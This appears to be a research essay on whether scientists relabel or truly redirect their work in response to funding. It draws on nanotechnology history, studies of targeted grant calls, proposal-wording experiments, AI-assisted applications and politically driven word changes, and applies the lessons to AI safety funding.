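The term's promise attracts money, which gives scientists room to develop new fields, but it also puts pressure on them to show that their research is relevant to that promise. A chemist who adopts the label purely for the money has accepted a standard that funders can later apply, which is one way that relabelling research can end up changing its direction.

### How the field grew and then narrowed

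Grodal (2018), in *Field Expansion and Contraction*, followed five communities from the early 1980s to 2005. Futurists and government officials formed the core of the field, while service providers, entrepreneurs and scientists were on its periphery. Grodal distinguishes a field's social boundary, roughly who belongs to it, from its symbolic boundary, roughly what its name means.

The futurists and officials first widened both boundaries, because a bigger field could attract more money and prestige. The bigger field did attract both. Granqvist, Grodal and Woolley report in *Hedging your bets* that the United States and the European Union made nanotechnology a priority around 2000 and increased funding tenfold over the next five years.

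More resources attracted peripheral groups to nanotechnology, including scientists, entrepreneurs and service providers who claimed to be part of the field. Some of them stretched the meaning of "nanotechnology" further to make the field grow. This let in more people, who then had their own reasons to keep the definition loose.

Eventually this put both the field's identity and the core groups' access to its resources at risk, so those groups reversed course. They argued for a narrower definition and used it to police newcomers' claims to membership. Grodal found that groups with only a weak attachment to the field kept pursuing their own interests, whether or not the people using the field's name still fit its meaning.

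*Rage against Self-replicating Machines* (Granqvist and Laurila, 2011) covers American nanotechnology from 1986 to 2005 and describes how scientists separated their work from the futurists' stories. In one famous dispute, Eric Drexler, the futurist who had popularised the word "nanotechnology", and the chemist Richard Smalley argued over what the technology could ever achieve. *Bounding an emerging technology* (Kaplan and Radin, 2011) treats whose research counted as nanotechnology as a political question, with consequences for funding and legislation.

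People also joined the field for reasons other than money. Grodal and Granqvist (2014), in *Great Expectations*, found that emotional responses to what people were saying about nanotechnology played an important role in decisions to join. A scientist who began using the term in 2001 may have done so out of excitement, a need for funding, or both.

### Drexler's complaint

Drexler had used "nanotechnology" to mean manipulating individual atoms and molecules to make tiny machines. In 2003 he complained that the word had become "little more than a marketing term" and that scientists were relabelling work they had been doing for decades. Military.com's *"NANO" A GIGANTIC LABEL* reported his complaint alongside the $2.4 billion that Congress had recently earmarked for a national programme. It also quoted Mark Ratner, who had written an introduction to the subject and thought scientists were "dressing"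 up small-scale chemistry, biology and materials science.

Drexler had a stake in the matter, because little if any of this money was going to the kind of project he had in mind. His complaint fits the narrowing stage of Grodal's account, in which founders try to take back a word that others have made profitable. The complaint may still be right, since Schummer, in *'Societal and Ethical Implications of Nanotechnology'*, also observed that researchers in almost every science and engineering discipline were relabelling their cutting-edge work "nano", without having much new in common.

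Bennett and Sarewitz (2005) thought opportunism was almost certainly one reason "nano" spread through article titles and grant proposals, but they also credited advances that allowed new kinds of research at the nanoscale. Their view has some support, because the prefix began to spread in the early 1990s, years before the big increase in funding. That increase therefore cannot have started the trend, though it may well have sped it up.

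Someone at a Lancaster University seminar asked what would happen if nanotechnology went out of fashion and the word doomed any grant application that contained it. In *The irresistible rise of nano-gizmology*, on his blog Soft Machines, the physicist Richard Jones wrote that his first thought was that scientists would relabel their work yet again and carry on as before. American scientists have since faced something similar with other words, as Scienceline's *Gold standard science* (2025) describes.

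He then changed his mind and decided that two changes in academic science would outlast the label. Scientists had become used to working across disciplines, and they had shifted from testing theories and characterising materials to making functional devices. In the industries he knew best, he saw much more continuity with older colloid and polymer science. Rip and Voß point out that colloid science itself started out as an umbrella term in the 1910s and 1920s.

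Jones was giving one well-placed scientist's impression, but if he is right, whether scientists had merely relabelled their work depends on when one looks. A chemist who put "nano" on an old project in 2001 might have been building devices with physicists by 2008. Statistical studies of targeted calls show that changing topic is hard, so it would make sense for scientists to change their words first and their work later, if at all.

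None of these histories shows how common relabelling was. The nearest thing to a count is a finding, cited by Granqvist and colleagues, that only 298 of 1,682 firms in five nanotechnology directories, or 18 percent, had nanotechnology capabilities. The other 82 percent may not have relabelled anything, since a directory may include firms that only advise or supply an industry.

Some executives whose firms had nanotechnology capabilities avoided the label, and many used it at times and distanced themselves from it at others. They worried, among other things, about promising more than they could credibly deliver. Scientists may have hesitated for similar reasons. If so, a count of "nano" papers would miss some nanotechnology as well as include some ordinary chemistry.

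### How far AI safety resembles nanotechnology

AI safety was also started by people who speculated about machines that didn't yet exist. The two fields share an institution, the Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded and whose current call for AI projects lists automated nanotechnology among its topics. People dispute the meaning of "AI safety" much as they disputed the meaning of "nanotechnology", and researchers could relabel plenty of existing work, such as research on calibration or reliability, as AI safety with little change.

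AI safety research also shows signs of narrowing. Ren and colleagues want to exclude research goals that they can't separate from general AI progress, and Open Philanthropy wouldn't fund jailbreak research about mere mistakes. But Open Philanthropy was also trying to bring new people in, so a narrow call for proposals isn't always a defence against newcomers.

Sustainability research, the other case that Rip and Voß study, may resemble AI safety more closely than nanotechnology does. Nanotechnology was promoted for the opportunities it could bring, while "sustainability research" refers to a problem that society wants to solve. It never became as established as nanotechnology because several labels, such as "earth system science" and "global change research", competed to describe similar work. "AI safety" also refers to a problem, and it competes with "AI security", "reliability" and "trustworthy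 AI". Researchers can switch among these labels when funding shifts. Anyone who counts papers containing the word "safety" could mistake such a switch for a change in the amount of safety research.

Nanotechnology, unlike AI safety, had a definition based on size. The definition was contested and let in a great deal of ordinary science, but a reviewer could at least ask how small the structures were. No similar measurement can establish that a project will reduce harm from AI, so exaggerated claims are probably harder to catch in AI safety.

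Mislabeled research could do more damage in AI safety than it did in nanotechnology, because capabilities work that passes as safety research could add to the danger the funder wants to reduce. Chemistry that passed as nanotechnology was still useful, and the public mostly lost some of the novelty it had paid for.

Many capabilities researchers have little need to call their work safety research. A chemist who wanted a share of the new nanotechnology money in 2003 had to say "nano", but an AI company can raise far more by promising better models than it could get from a safety grant. It may talk about safety for other reasons, such as its reputation or the prospect of regulation, but grants are unlikely to be the main reason.

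University groups face more temptation, because a safety grant may be their only way to run experiments on a large model. But many must convince one of a few dozen specialist grantmakers, who can examine a claim more closely than officials who were spreading billions of dollars across the physical sciences. A large gift of computing with unsettled terms, such as Nvidia's to British researchers, is closer to the conditions under which the "nano" label spread.

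## Do targeted calls change what scientists study?

To measure how common relabelling and redirection are, economists have turned from interviews to applications and publications. They have mostly studied targeted calls, which are funding competitions limited to a topic the funder has chosen. Their results are easier to interpret with some idea of what relabelling and redirection each require of a research group.

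### What relabelling and redirection cost

The numbers in this illustration are invented. A funder announces a call, and an application that fits its topic would raise a group's chance of winning a 150-unit grant by ten percentage points, adding 15 units to its expected grant income. Relabelling existing work to fit the call costs 2 units, mostly for the time spent rewriting an introduction. Redirecting the research costs 40, because the group has to learn a new literature, buy equipment and abandon half-finished experiments. A group that already works on the topic has no extra costs.

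| Response | Added income | Cost | Net gain | Net gain if the funder checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already on topic | 15 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Relabelling | 15 | 2 | 13 | −3 |
| Redirection | 15 | 40 | −25 | −25 |

In the last column, the funder catches one in five relabelled projects, and a group that is caught loses 80 units through a cancelled grant and a damaged reputation. The expected loss is a fifth of 80, or 16, which exceeds the gain of 13. With a loss of 80, relabelling is no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection passes about 16 percent.

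Even with checking, a group far from the topic would lose 25 units by changing its work, so it probably won't apply. To attract it, the funder would have to offer a grant of more than 400 instead of 150.

A group just outside the topic might be able to change its work for 5 units and gain 10 by doing so. Relabelling would gain it 13, so that is the better choice if nobody checks. If the funder does check, the group does best by doing the new research. Checks may therefore do the most good among groups that are already close to what the funder wants.

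The illustration leaves out scientists who would refuse to misdescribe their work for any amount of money, and those who would enjoy a new topic or benefit from it for years after the grant ended. It also treats the cost of redirection as known, when in practice someone has to estimate it.

### The price of a small change of direction

The best-known estimate comes from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. Most of its competitions let scientists propose their own topics, but it also issues requests for applications, which set money aside for research it thinks is missing. For instance, one request after the 2016 Zika outbreak covered a Zika vaccine and defences against many other pathogens.

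In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used these requests to work out how much money it takes to change a scientist's research direction. He paired each of roughly 140,000 potential applicants with the requests that person could have answered, which produced about 20.2 million pairs. The average chance that a given scientist applied to a given request was only about 5.5 in 10,000.

For each pair, Myers calculated how closely the scientist's earlier papers resembled the request. He used the algorithm behind the "related articles" feature of PubMed, a database of medical literature. It gives two texts a high score if both refer often to the same topics, and it gives rare topics more weight. A shared mention of a particular monkey virus raises the score more than a shared mention of patients, because it is better evidence that the two texts come from neighbouring fields.

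Myers also had to account for competition, because a request offering more funding attracts more competitors, which makes it less attractive than its size suggests. He estimated how many competitors each scientist should have expected, then compared requests with that number held constant.

Similarity affected the decision to apply far more than money did. In one version of the analysis, Myers found that an increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely values spread around their average) in similarity raised the chance of applying by 17.5 in 10,000, while the same relative increase in the money available raised it by 4.1 in 10,000. The effect of similarity was concentrated among the closest matches. Being in the top percentile had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions*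 (2020).

From these comparisons, Myers estimated that a scientist would need a fourfold increase in expected funding to accept a next project one standard deviation further from their earlier work. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) quotes the same multiple from an early draft, which put the increase at $1 million a year. The published paper's abstract gives no dollar figure and says only that even a small change takes "a substantial amount of funding".

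One standard deviation is a modest distance. In Myers's example, all the projects are within virology. A team has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, and its typical next project would be a DNA vaccine against a monkey immunodeficiency virus. A project one standard deviation closer to the old work would be a monkey trial of a dengue vaccine, and a project one standard deviation further away would be a new method of tracking genetic changes in viruses.

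In their first year, awards made through NIH requests for targeted research were about 9 percent larger than open awards in the same research area and period, or about 22 percent larger when Myers compared awards to the same scientist. Both figures are far below a fourfold difference. A premium of that size can attract scientists who already work on similar topics, but it is unlikely to bring in many others. The requests therefore probably shaped the applicant pool mostly by selecting scientists whose work was already close to the topic.

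Myers's results also bear on relabelling. In the illustration, a new introduction costs 2 units however far a group is from the topic. If that had been true at the NIH, many scientists from distant fields should have applied, but they rarely did. The NIH convenes a special panel to review each request, and an outsider probably can't convince specialists with wording alone. Relabelling may have been easy for scientists already close to the topic, but Myers's data wouldn't distinguish them from well-matched applicants.

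Redirecting scientists may cost more at the NIH than elsewhere, for two reasons. A single piece of laboratory equipment routinely costs more than $100,000. NIH staff also told Myers that they use requests to fill gaps in what the agency funds, and scientists may have left those gaps because the topics didn't appeal to them. AI safety has attracted a good deal of interest without a call, so a funder might be able to pay less to attract researchers.

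Larger grants with no topic attached may not change what scientists study either. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) reports a survey experiment in which US professors considered a hypothetical grant of random size and length that they could spend on any project. Larger grants made them slightly more likely to say they would expand projects already under way, and slightly less likely to choose projects unrelated to their current work. Changing a grant by a realistic 15 to 30 percent altered the chance of choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. A large compute grant with few restrictions might likewise let AI groups do more of what they were already doing.

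### Twenty-one calls in Sweden

Myers mainly studied the decision to apply. Mancuso and Broström (2023), in *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention*, followed what applicants published afterwards, including those who lost. Losing applicants are a useful comparison because they also wrote a proposal for the money but were not paid to carry it out.

The Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research gave Mancuso and Broström its records of 21 targeted calls held between 2011 and 2018. Some were on computing subjects, such as cybersecurity, "smart systems" and big data, and others were on energy materials, infection biology or the extraction of metals from ore. The foundation received 1,234 applications from 931 people. It sent 611 applications to outside reviewers and funded 152, about one in eight of the total.

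Mancuso and Broström then assembled a pool of scientists who could have applied but didn't. These scientists worked in Sweden, were publishing around the time of the call, and wrote for journals in the same subject categories as the applicants. Including the applicants, the data covered more than 156,000 pairs of a scientist and a call.

To track research topics, they used topic similarity, a number that says how closely the text of a scientist's papers matches the text of a call. They calculated it in several steps:

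1. They took the title and abstract of every paper, removed common words and numbers, and reduced the remaining words to their stems, so that "material" and "materials" counted as the same word.
2. They gave more weight to words that are rare across the whole collection.
3. They used a technique called latent semantic analysis to reduce the vocabulary to 200 topics, each based on words that tend to appear together. This lets a paper and a call score as similar even when they use different words for the same subject.
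4. They scored each paper against the call, averaged the scores of each scientist's papers for every year from five years before the call to five years after it, and smoothed the result over three years.

The raw score has no natural unit, so they expressed it in standard deviations.

A rise in an applicant's score after a call doesn't show that the call caused it. The whole field may have been moving in that direction, and the funder may have chosen the topic for that reason. Mancuso and Broström dealt with this by using difference-in-differences, a method that compares how much two groups changed:

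*effect = (applicants after − applicants before) − (non-applicants after − non-applicants before)*

In a hypothetical example, applicants' average similarity rises from 0.50 to 0.70, while non-applicants' rises from 0.50 to 0.58. The estimated effect is the applicants' increase minus the rest of the field's, or 0.20 − 0.08 = 0.12.

The estimate depends on the assumption that both groups would have changed equally without the call. To make that more plausible, Mancuso and Broström matched applicants with non-applicants on seniority, gender, publication record, and topic scores in each of the five years before the call. They found no significant sign that the groups had already been diverging.

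After the calls, applicants moved towards the topic by 0.123 standard deviations more than non-applicants did, and losing applicants by 0.116 more. Both results were statistically significant. When Mancuso and Broström compared winners with losers, the difference was −0.016, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The shift of 0.123 standard deviations is small. If scores followed a bell curve, it would take someone from the middle of the field to about the 55th percentile. Winners also moved no further than losers, though a funder would expect them to because it pays them to work on its topic.

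Mancuso and Broström looked for reasons they might have missed an effect of the money. Winners could have hired staff and published many extra papers on other subjects, which would have lowered their average score, but they didn't publish significantly more than losers. The study also found no sign that the shift was still growing at the end of the five years. It found weak evidence that junior male winners moved away from the topic, relative to losers. With only 152 winning applications, though, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

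Winners may also have nearly finished the work already. Mancuso and Broström suggest that reviewers could have favoured projects already under way, and that the researchers then moved on to something else. That fits the New Zealand scientists who gathered most of their data before they applied. Such a grant works rather like a prize, because it rewards people who were already working on the topic when the funder announced it.

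### Why losing applicants moved too

Mancuso and Broström favor the explanation that applying itself draws scientists toward the topic. To write a good proposal, scientists have to read about the topic, develop ideas and find collaborators. After doing that work, they may look for funding elsewhere if they are rejected. Applicants who passed the foundation's first screening moved somewhat more toward the topic than those who failed it, which fits this explanation if the better proposals took more work. But applicants who already had a project on the topic would also have been more likely to pass.

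Applicants may also have decided to change topics before the call came out. A computer scientist who decided in January to work on security might apply to a cybersecurity call in March. She would publish security papers with or without the grant, but the call would seem to have prompted them.

Matching on five years of earlier papers helps only if a change of plan already shows in published work. Mancuso and Broström accept that some applicants propose work they have already begun, but they think a targeted call leaves little room for this. The Copenhagen scientist's group was able to do it, though, by choosing among ten half-started projects according to the current call. Mancuso and Broström (2026) say in the journal version of the study, *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, that they haven't conclusively separated the effect of a call from the selection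 of people who answer it.

The remaining possibility is that the applicants changed their vocabulary. Topic similarity depends entirely on titles and abstracts, so it can't distinguish a change in the research from a change in how it is described. An engineering group might start calling its control software a "smart system" in a proposal and keep the phrase in its next few papers. It would have no reason to drop the phrase after losing the grant, especially if other funders liked it too.

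This explanation fits the similarity between winners and losers well. New experiments usually need money, so winners should find them easier to run, but losers can adopt new wording just as easily as winners can. The same similarity would also appear if losers found money elsewhere and did the new research.

A group that relabels its old experiments will usually still name the same materials, methods and results in its abstract, which limits how much its score can rise. But a shift as small as 0.12 standard deviations wouldn't require much new vocabulary.

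Comparing loosely worded calls with narrow ones could help show whether applicants change their research or only how they describe it. Almost any engineer can describe a project as a smart system, but few can describe unrelated work as extracting metals from ore. If applicants to loosely worded calls shifted much more than applicants to narrow ones, a change in vocabulary would be the more likely explanation. Researchers could also compare the data and methods in a sample of full papers from before and after a call, since abstracts mostly leave these out.

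The answer affects how closely funders should monitor grant holders. Mancuso and Broström suggest that a funder might monitor them less closely if it believes its calls work mainly through their wording and publicity. That is reasonable if applicants really took up new research. If many of them only changed their vocabulary, less monitoring would make relabelling harder to detect and therefore more rewarding.

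### Evidence that depends less on wording

Researchers can partly avoid the problem by using citations between papers, rather than the papers' wording, to sort them into topics. A group can add some fashionable references to an introduction, but most of its references will still be to the methods and results it relies on.

In *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, Madsen and Nielsen (2024) used citations to study 10,475 grant recipients in physics, engineering and bioscience in Britain. Scientists who won grants on topics set by the funder changed their research more than similar scientists who won grants for their own ideas. Both groups tended to return to their original interests after their grants ended.

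That is better evidence of redirection than the Swedish study provides, because new wording alone would not have moved a paper into another citation cluster. It also suggests the redirection was temporary. According to Mancuso and Broström, Myers found that winners at the NIH also published papers close to the request at first, then moved away from it within about five years.

RoRI, an institute that studies how research is run, examined programmes in Norway and Switzerland in *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?* It found no clear evidence that targeted grants led to larger or more abrupt changes of topic than open ones. It also found that "targeted funding" covers programmes with very different aims and designs, which may partly explain why its results differ from the British ones.

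RoRI found that papers acknowledging a targeted grant had a more distinctive topic than the same researchers' wider output. The grant may have paid for a real side project while the rest of the group carried on as before. But scientists also choose which papers acknowledge a grant. A group with ten new papers could credit the grant only in the three that happen to fit its topic. Judging the programme by those three would overstate how much it had changed the group's research.

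A larger comparison may narrow the disagreement. *Research funding landscape analysis and effects of targeted funding for societal challenges*, by Brady, Traag and colleagues, describes data on more than 10,000 targeted grants and 80,000 open ones from Swiss, Norwegian and Danish funders, again with topics based on citations. Initial results suggested that researchers' publications align closely with targeted funding. Such alignment can come from selection, since a funder that picks specialists in its topic will get papers that match it.

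Funders seem to change what scientists study more when they set out to recruit newcomers. In *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research*, Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues (2026) studied clean energy grants from the US Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation. After scientists won a grant, their papers moved closer to its topic than the papers of matched controls did. The effect was largest for ARPA-E, an energy agency that tries to attract people from other fields, and smaller for general calls.

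Popp and colleagues analysed text, so some of that movement could be a change in vocabulary. If their controls had not applied for the same grants, applying could also explain some of it, as in Sweden. Still, the difference between ARPA-E and the general calls is encouraging for a funder that wants newcomers, as Open Philanthropy did.

Newcomers may produce weaker research, at least for a while. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) concludes from its own publication data that moving scientists away from familiar areas could make their work less influential. It also repeats an earlier conclusion that the best way to promote a topic is to fund people who already work on it. A safety funder that followed this advice would redirect few researchers and have less reason to worry about relabelling, but it would depend on a small pool of specialists.

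### Projects that changed more than their papers

The most direct comparison of funded projects' descriptions with the papers they produced comes from European health research, in *Evolution of public funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (Fajardo-Ortiz, Thijs and colleagues, 2023). The European Union wanted research that was closer to patients and health systems, and it wrote its calls accordingly. The researchers trained software to sort projects into five levels, from basic biology to health policy.

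Descriptions of the EU's collaborative projects moved strongly towards diagnosis, population health and health systems between the funding programme that began in 2007 and its successor. The resulting papers moved less, and basic biomedical research remained central to them. Over the same period, European grants without set topics continued to support mostly basic research, as did two of the American programmes that Fajardo-Ortiz and colleagues used for comparison.

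Relabelling may explain some of the gap between descriptions and papers. A laboratory that studies how a protein behaves in heart cells could promise better care for heart patients, then publish on the protein. But the gap can also have innocent causes. A project on health systems may produce guidelines or training instead of papers, while the biologists in the same consortium publish many papers. Papers also take years to appear, so recent changes in the work may not show up yet.

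Even so, comparing what a group promised with what it published is a better test for relabelling than a similarity score. But Fajardo-Ortiz and colleagues compared whole portfolios. To show that a particular group relabelled its work, someone would have to compare its promises and publications project by project.

### What carries over to AI

None of these studies covers a call for AI safety research. The closest are the Swedish calls on computing.

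Redirection is probably cheaper in AI than in medicine. A group that already tests language models can often write new tests for them without buying equipment or breeding animals. If this cut the cost of redirection in the illustration from 40 units to 10, redirection would gain the group 5 units, so a call could produce new research even without a larger grant. But relabelling would still gain the group 13 units if nobody checked. A funder that wanted new research would have to check applications or, as Open Philanthropy did for some topics, require experiments that the old project couldn't supply.

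Changing direction in a project that trains large models may mean repeating expensive training runs. A grant of computing time directly lowers that cost, so it could do more to encourage a change of direction than a cash grant of the same value, provided the group spends the time on new experiments rather than its old ones.

The effect of a call would also be harder to measure in AI. The field's vocabulary changes quickly, and the release of one influential model can change the wording used in thousands of abstracts within months. Difference-in-differences removes such a change only if it affects applicants and non-applicants equally. Researchers who follow safety funding closely are also likely to follow new models and safety arguments closely, so their wording might have changed faster than other researchers' even without a call.

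## How much the wording of a proposal matters

Rewriting an introduction takes little effort, but it helps only if reviewers respond to the wording. Researchers have tested this in two quite different ways, and the results seem to conflict.

### An experiment with missing proposals

*Do grant proposal texts matter for funding decisions?* (Simsek, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2024) reports an experiment by the Dutch Research Council, the main science funder in the Netherlands. The experiment used 182 social science and humanities applications from the first round of a 2018 competition for €800,000 early-career grants. Fifty-eight regular panelists scored the applications as usual, and only their scores counted. The council also recruited 41 "shadow" panelists and randomly assigned 20 to read applicants' CVs and full proposals, and 21 to read the CVs with only a one-paragraph summary of the research.

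If the full proposal affects panelists' judgement, two people who have both read it should agree more often than two people of whom only one has. Simsek and colleagues checked how often a shadow panelist and a regular panelist preferred the same application in a pair. They agreed 58.9 percent of the time when both had read the proposals and 55.2 percent when the shadow panelist had seen only summaries, compared with the 50 percent expected from random choices. The 3.7-point difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.43).

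Two panelists who had both read the full texts agreed on which research plan was better only 53.4 percent of the time, compared with 59.7 percent for which CV was better. Polishing the plan is therefore an unreliable way to win, because another panelist is almost as likely to prefer a competing plan.

Simsek and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment was small and could have missed a modest effect. It also stopped before the later rounds, in which outside experts read the proposals. The bigger problem for relabelling is that every panelist saw a summary. Applicants who relabel a project state its new topic in the first paragraph, and the summary was a paragraph of that kind, so the experiment tested only the value of the text after it. The competition also had no set theme, so applicants gained nothing by appearing to fit one.

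Some AI funders first ask applicants for a text not much longer than the Dutch summary, such as Open Philanthropy's 300-word expression of interest. The Dutch result suggests that funders lose little accuracy by screening on such short texts, but these texts contain mostly the part of an application that is easiest to reframe.

### Promotional words and winning proposals

Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science*, compared the full text of winning and losing grant applications. They studied 13,520 applications made to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder in Denmark, from 2015 to 2022. They also studied 2,649 applications to the NIH and 561 to the National Science Foundation (NSF), all from one American university. In each application, they counted promotional words such as "groundbreaking", "unique" and "vital",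 using a list of 139 that other researchers had drawn up from funded NIH grants. In the median proposal, about one word in a hundred was on the list.

At the Danish foundation, each additional percentage point in a proposal's share of promotional words was associated with 46 percent higher odds of funding. In a proposal of average length, 2,859 words, that is about 29 more promotional words. Peng and colleagues estimate that a proposal with the median share had a 14.8 percent chance of funding, and 46 percent higher odds would raise that to about 20 percent. They also report that the chance nearly doubles, from 11 to 21 percent, but by the same arithmetic this requires an increase of about two percentage points, which is the difference between hardly any promotional words and twice the median share. The link was similar but somewhat weaker in the American applications.

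Peng and colleagues controlled for 13 other characteristics of the applicants and their texts, including past citations, earlier grants and readability. But nobody assigned the words at random, and applicants with better projects may feel freer to praise them. Some words on the list also describe facts. A team can't honestly call itself "international" or "experienced" unless it is, so reviewers may be rewarding the foreign partners or the experience. The list also includes "robust", "scalable" and "safer", which would often be technical terms in an AI safety proposal.

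To explore how promotional words might have their effect, Peng and colleagues used software to replace them with neutral synonyms. Another program then rated the tone of both versions. When every promotional word was replaced, the rating fell for about nine in ten of the American proposals. No reviewer read the altered versions, so the test shows only that promotional words sound positive, and the list's compilers had chosen the words on nearly that basis.

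The two sets of results are compatible. A difference of five percentage points in the chance of winning is easy to detect in 13,520 applications but could easily be missed in 182. Peng and colleagues also compared winners with losers, so their estimate includes the effect of anything that tends to accompany confident prose and that their controls missed. One example is a more promising idea, which the Dutch panelists might have recognised from the summary alone. Peng and colleagues also found that promotional words were most concentrated in the first and last 500 words of a proposal. If reviewers form most of their impression from the opening, a good summary may influence them nearly as much as the full text. *The effect of writing style on success in grant applications* also finds that some features of applicants' writing raise their scores, but style explains only a moderate part of the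 variation.

On this evidence, wording probably helps a little, mostly in close decisions. But both studies concern how well an applicant presents an idea, whereas relabelling changes what the applicant says the idea is for. Unlike "groundbreaking", which fits a proposal on any subject, the label "AI safety" can decide whether a proposal is eligible at all, so its effect in a targeted call could be far larger than a few percentage points. To measure that effect, a funder would have to show reviewers two versions of the same project, one with its old introduction and one with an introduction rewritten for the call.

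### What language models change

Language models can produce that second version in seconds. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, looked for signs of this in about 1,600 NSF applications and 4,100 NIH applications from 2021 to 2025. Two American universities provided these confidential texts, including the rejected ones. The researchers also used the abstracts of all the awards that the two agencies made public.

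They estimated how much of each abstract a language model had written or altered. They took abstracts from 2021, before such tools were common, had GPT-3.5 rewrite them, and recorded which words became more or less frequent. By this measure, use of language models rose sharply from 2023. They then compared each researcher's more AI-assisted applications with the same person's less assisted ones, which removes the effect of stable differences in talent or field.

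NIH proposals at the 75th percentile of AI use were about four percentage points more likely to be funded than those at the 25th. The NSF showed no detectable difference. At both agencies, abstracts with more AI assistance were closer in meaning to projects the agency had funded the year before. Among awards, this similarity was greater by four or five points on a 100-point scale.

Researchers may be using language models to describe old projects in a funder's preferred terms. Qian and colleagues tested a version of this explanation by having a model rewrite abstracts from 2021 without changing the science. On average, the rewritten abstracts were no closer to recently funded work than the originals. They conclude that the ideas had changed, not only the wording.

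The test is stronger evidence against a side effect of ordinary AI editing than against deliberate relabelling. It used a general rewrite, and an instruction to "make this sound like what the NIH funds" might well move an abstract further. Researchers' more AI-assisted proposals were also no further from their own earlier proposals, which is consistent with relabelling. The researchers might have moved towards the funder without measurably leaving their own line of work by changing emphasis, or by picking the most fundable of several projects, as the Copenhagen scientist's group did.

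Qian and colleagues also warn that researchers may use AI more often for safe, incremental projects, which could have done better at the NIH even without it. They tentatively suggest that language models speed up communication more than research. The Northwestern Innovation Institute, where some of them work, states this more firmly in its summary. But Qian and colleagues didn't measure the time or money spent on writing, so their results are consistent with the idea that reframing takes less time or money with language models, but don't establish it.

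Relabelling a project already took little effort in the previous section's cost model, so a language model would add little to the gain from any one application. It could make more difference by letting a group tailor one project to ten calls instead of two. Times Higher Education's *Research funders 'flooded with AI-assisted applications'* (2026) reports RoRI's figures for 12 funders around the world, which received on average 57 percent more applications in 2025 than in 2022. For the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships, the rise was 142 percent. RoRI's director, James Wilsdon, and Geraint Rees of University College London say that nobody can yet determine how much of this growth comes from AI.

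An NIH notice that took effect in September 2025 limits each lead researcher to six applications a year (NIH, 2025). The NIH has also declared applications "substantially developed" by AI ineligible. Rees and Wilsdon think such bans are impossible to enforce. They want funders to give less weight to the proposal and more to a team's past work, which would also make rewriting an introduction less valuable. This would disadvantage newcomers, whom Open Philanthropy wanted to attract to AI safety, because they have no relevant record.

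### When a word becomes a liability

Researchers can also lose funding because of the words they use. After President Trump returned to office in January 2025, US agencies began screening grants for terms associated with climate change and with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). In March 2025, managers at the Agriculture Department's research service told staff to avoid submitting contracts and agreements that used any of more than 100 words and phrases, about a third of which concerned climate change.

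The environmental news outlet Grist counted NSF grants that mentioned "climate change" in the title or abstract, and found 889 in 2023 and 148 in 2025. In its original article, Grist called this a fall of 77 percent, but the counts give 83 percent. The 77 percent may come from a different starting year, since one of the article's charts measures change from 2021. A starting count of about 640 would give a 77 percent fall.

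Over the same period, Grist found that "extreme weather" became more common, and it attributes part of the change to researchers avoiding the politicised phrase "climate change". Trent Ford, the state climatologist of Illinois, told Grist that he now writes "weather extremes" or "weather variability" in proposals. He had seen grants that were obviously about climate change get approved without naming it. Ford's account is good evidence that researchers swap words, but the article's text doesn't give the number of extra grants that mention extreme weather, so readers can't tell from it whether those grants replace most of the 741 missing ones or only a few.

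Ford's own team applied to the NSF in late 2024 to study climate and Midwestern farming. In its proposal, the team promised to talk to a diverse group of farmers, wording that Ford said was required at the time. A few months later, the NSF asked the team to delete the line and confirm that it would talk to "all American farmers". The team agreed and got the grant.

An anonymous scientist at the Agriculture Department said that a project on growing plants without soil had little to do with climate change and carried the climate label only to satisfy the Biden administration. Under Trump, the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body then led by Elon Musk, eliminated projects with "CC" (for climate change) in front of their names, including the soil-free farming project.

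If that account is right, the funder's priorities led to the label, which didn't match the work. The account comes from one person and leaves open whether the project ever had a different description. But it illustrates how a label stays on the record after the people who rewarded it have gone, a drawback that isn't apparent within a single round of funding. AI researchers who adopted "safety" before officials began to drop the word run a similar risk.

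Some changes in wording may also change the research. Ethan Roberts, a union president at an Agriculture Department laboratory, gave Grist the example of research on soybean disease and weather. A scientist can ask how the disease behaves under certain conditions instead of how the climate affects it. The experiments might stay the same, or the team might gradually stop collecting the weather data.

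Scientists had already changed their wording during Trump's first term. WBUR's *Climate Scientists Watch Their Words, Hoping To Stave Off Funding Cuts* reported that NSF grants with "climate change" in their public summaries fell 40 percent in a single year. Austin Becker, who studies ports at the University of Rhode Island, told Grist that he replaced "climate" with "coastal resilience" in his work at that time and kept using the new phrase. Researchers therefore may not go back to their earlier wording if the politics change back.

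### Rewritten health grants

NIH grants provide better evidence because they often run for years and leave several versions of the same description. The Wall Street Journal reviewed thousands of applications from fiscal years 2024 and 2025 and found at least 600 renewal applications since October 2024 that had dropped terms such as "diverse", "underrepresented" and "disparities", according to News Sniffer's *US scientists axe 'woke' to keep cash flowing*. STAT's *Banned words, genericized brands, and organ donation opt-out policies* (2025) reports that Jeremy Berg, a former NIH official, found more than 700 multiyear grants whose titles changed between 2024 and 2025, most of them losing words like these. The two counts probably overlap, so they can't simply be added.

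A peer-reviewed analysis in *The BMJ* covered 17,701 new NIH awards. According to BMJ Group, the journal's publisher, words on lists of diversity-related terms became 25 percent less frequent in abstracts between January 2024 and June 2025. The sharpest drop, from 11.11 to 5.42 words per thousand, came between October and November 2024.

That timing makes it hard to attribute the drop to the new administration's rules. The election was on November 5, and applicants had written the proposals for November's awards months earlier. Someone may have edited the abstracts at the last minute, but the mix of grants could also have changed. The rate fell 51 percent in one month but only 25 percent over the whole period, so either October was unusually high or the rate later recovered.

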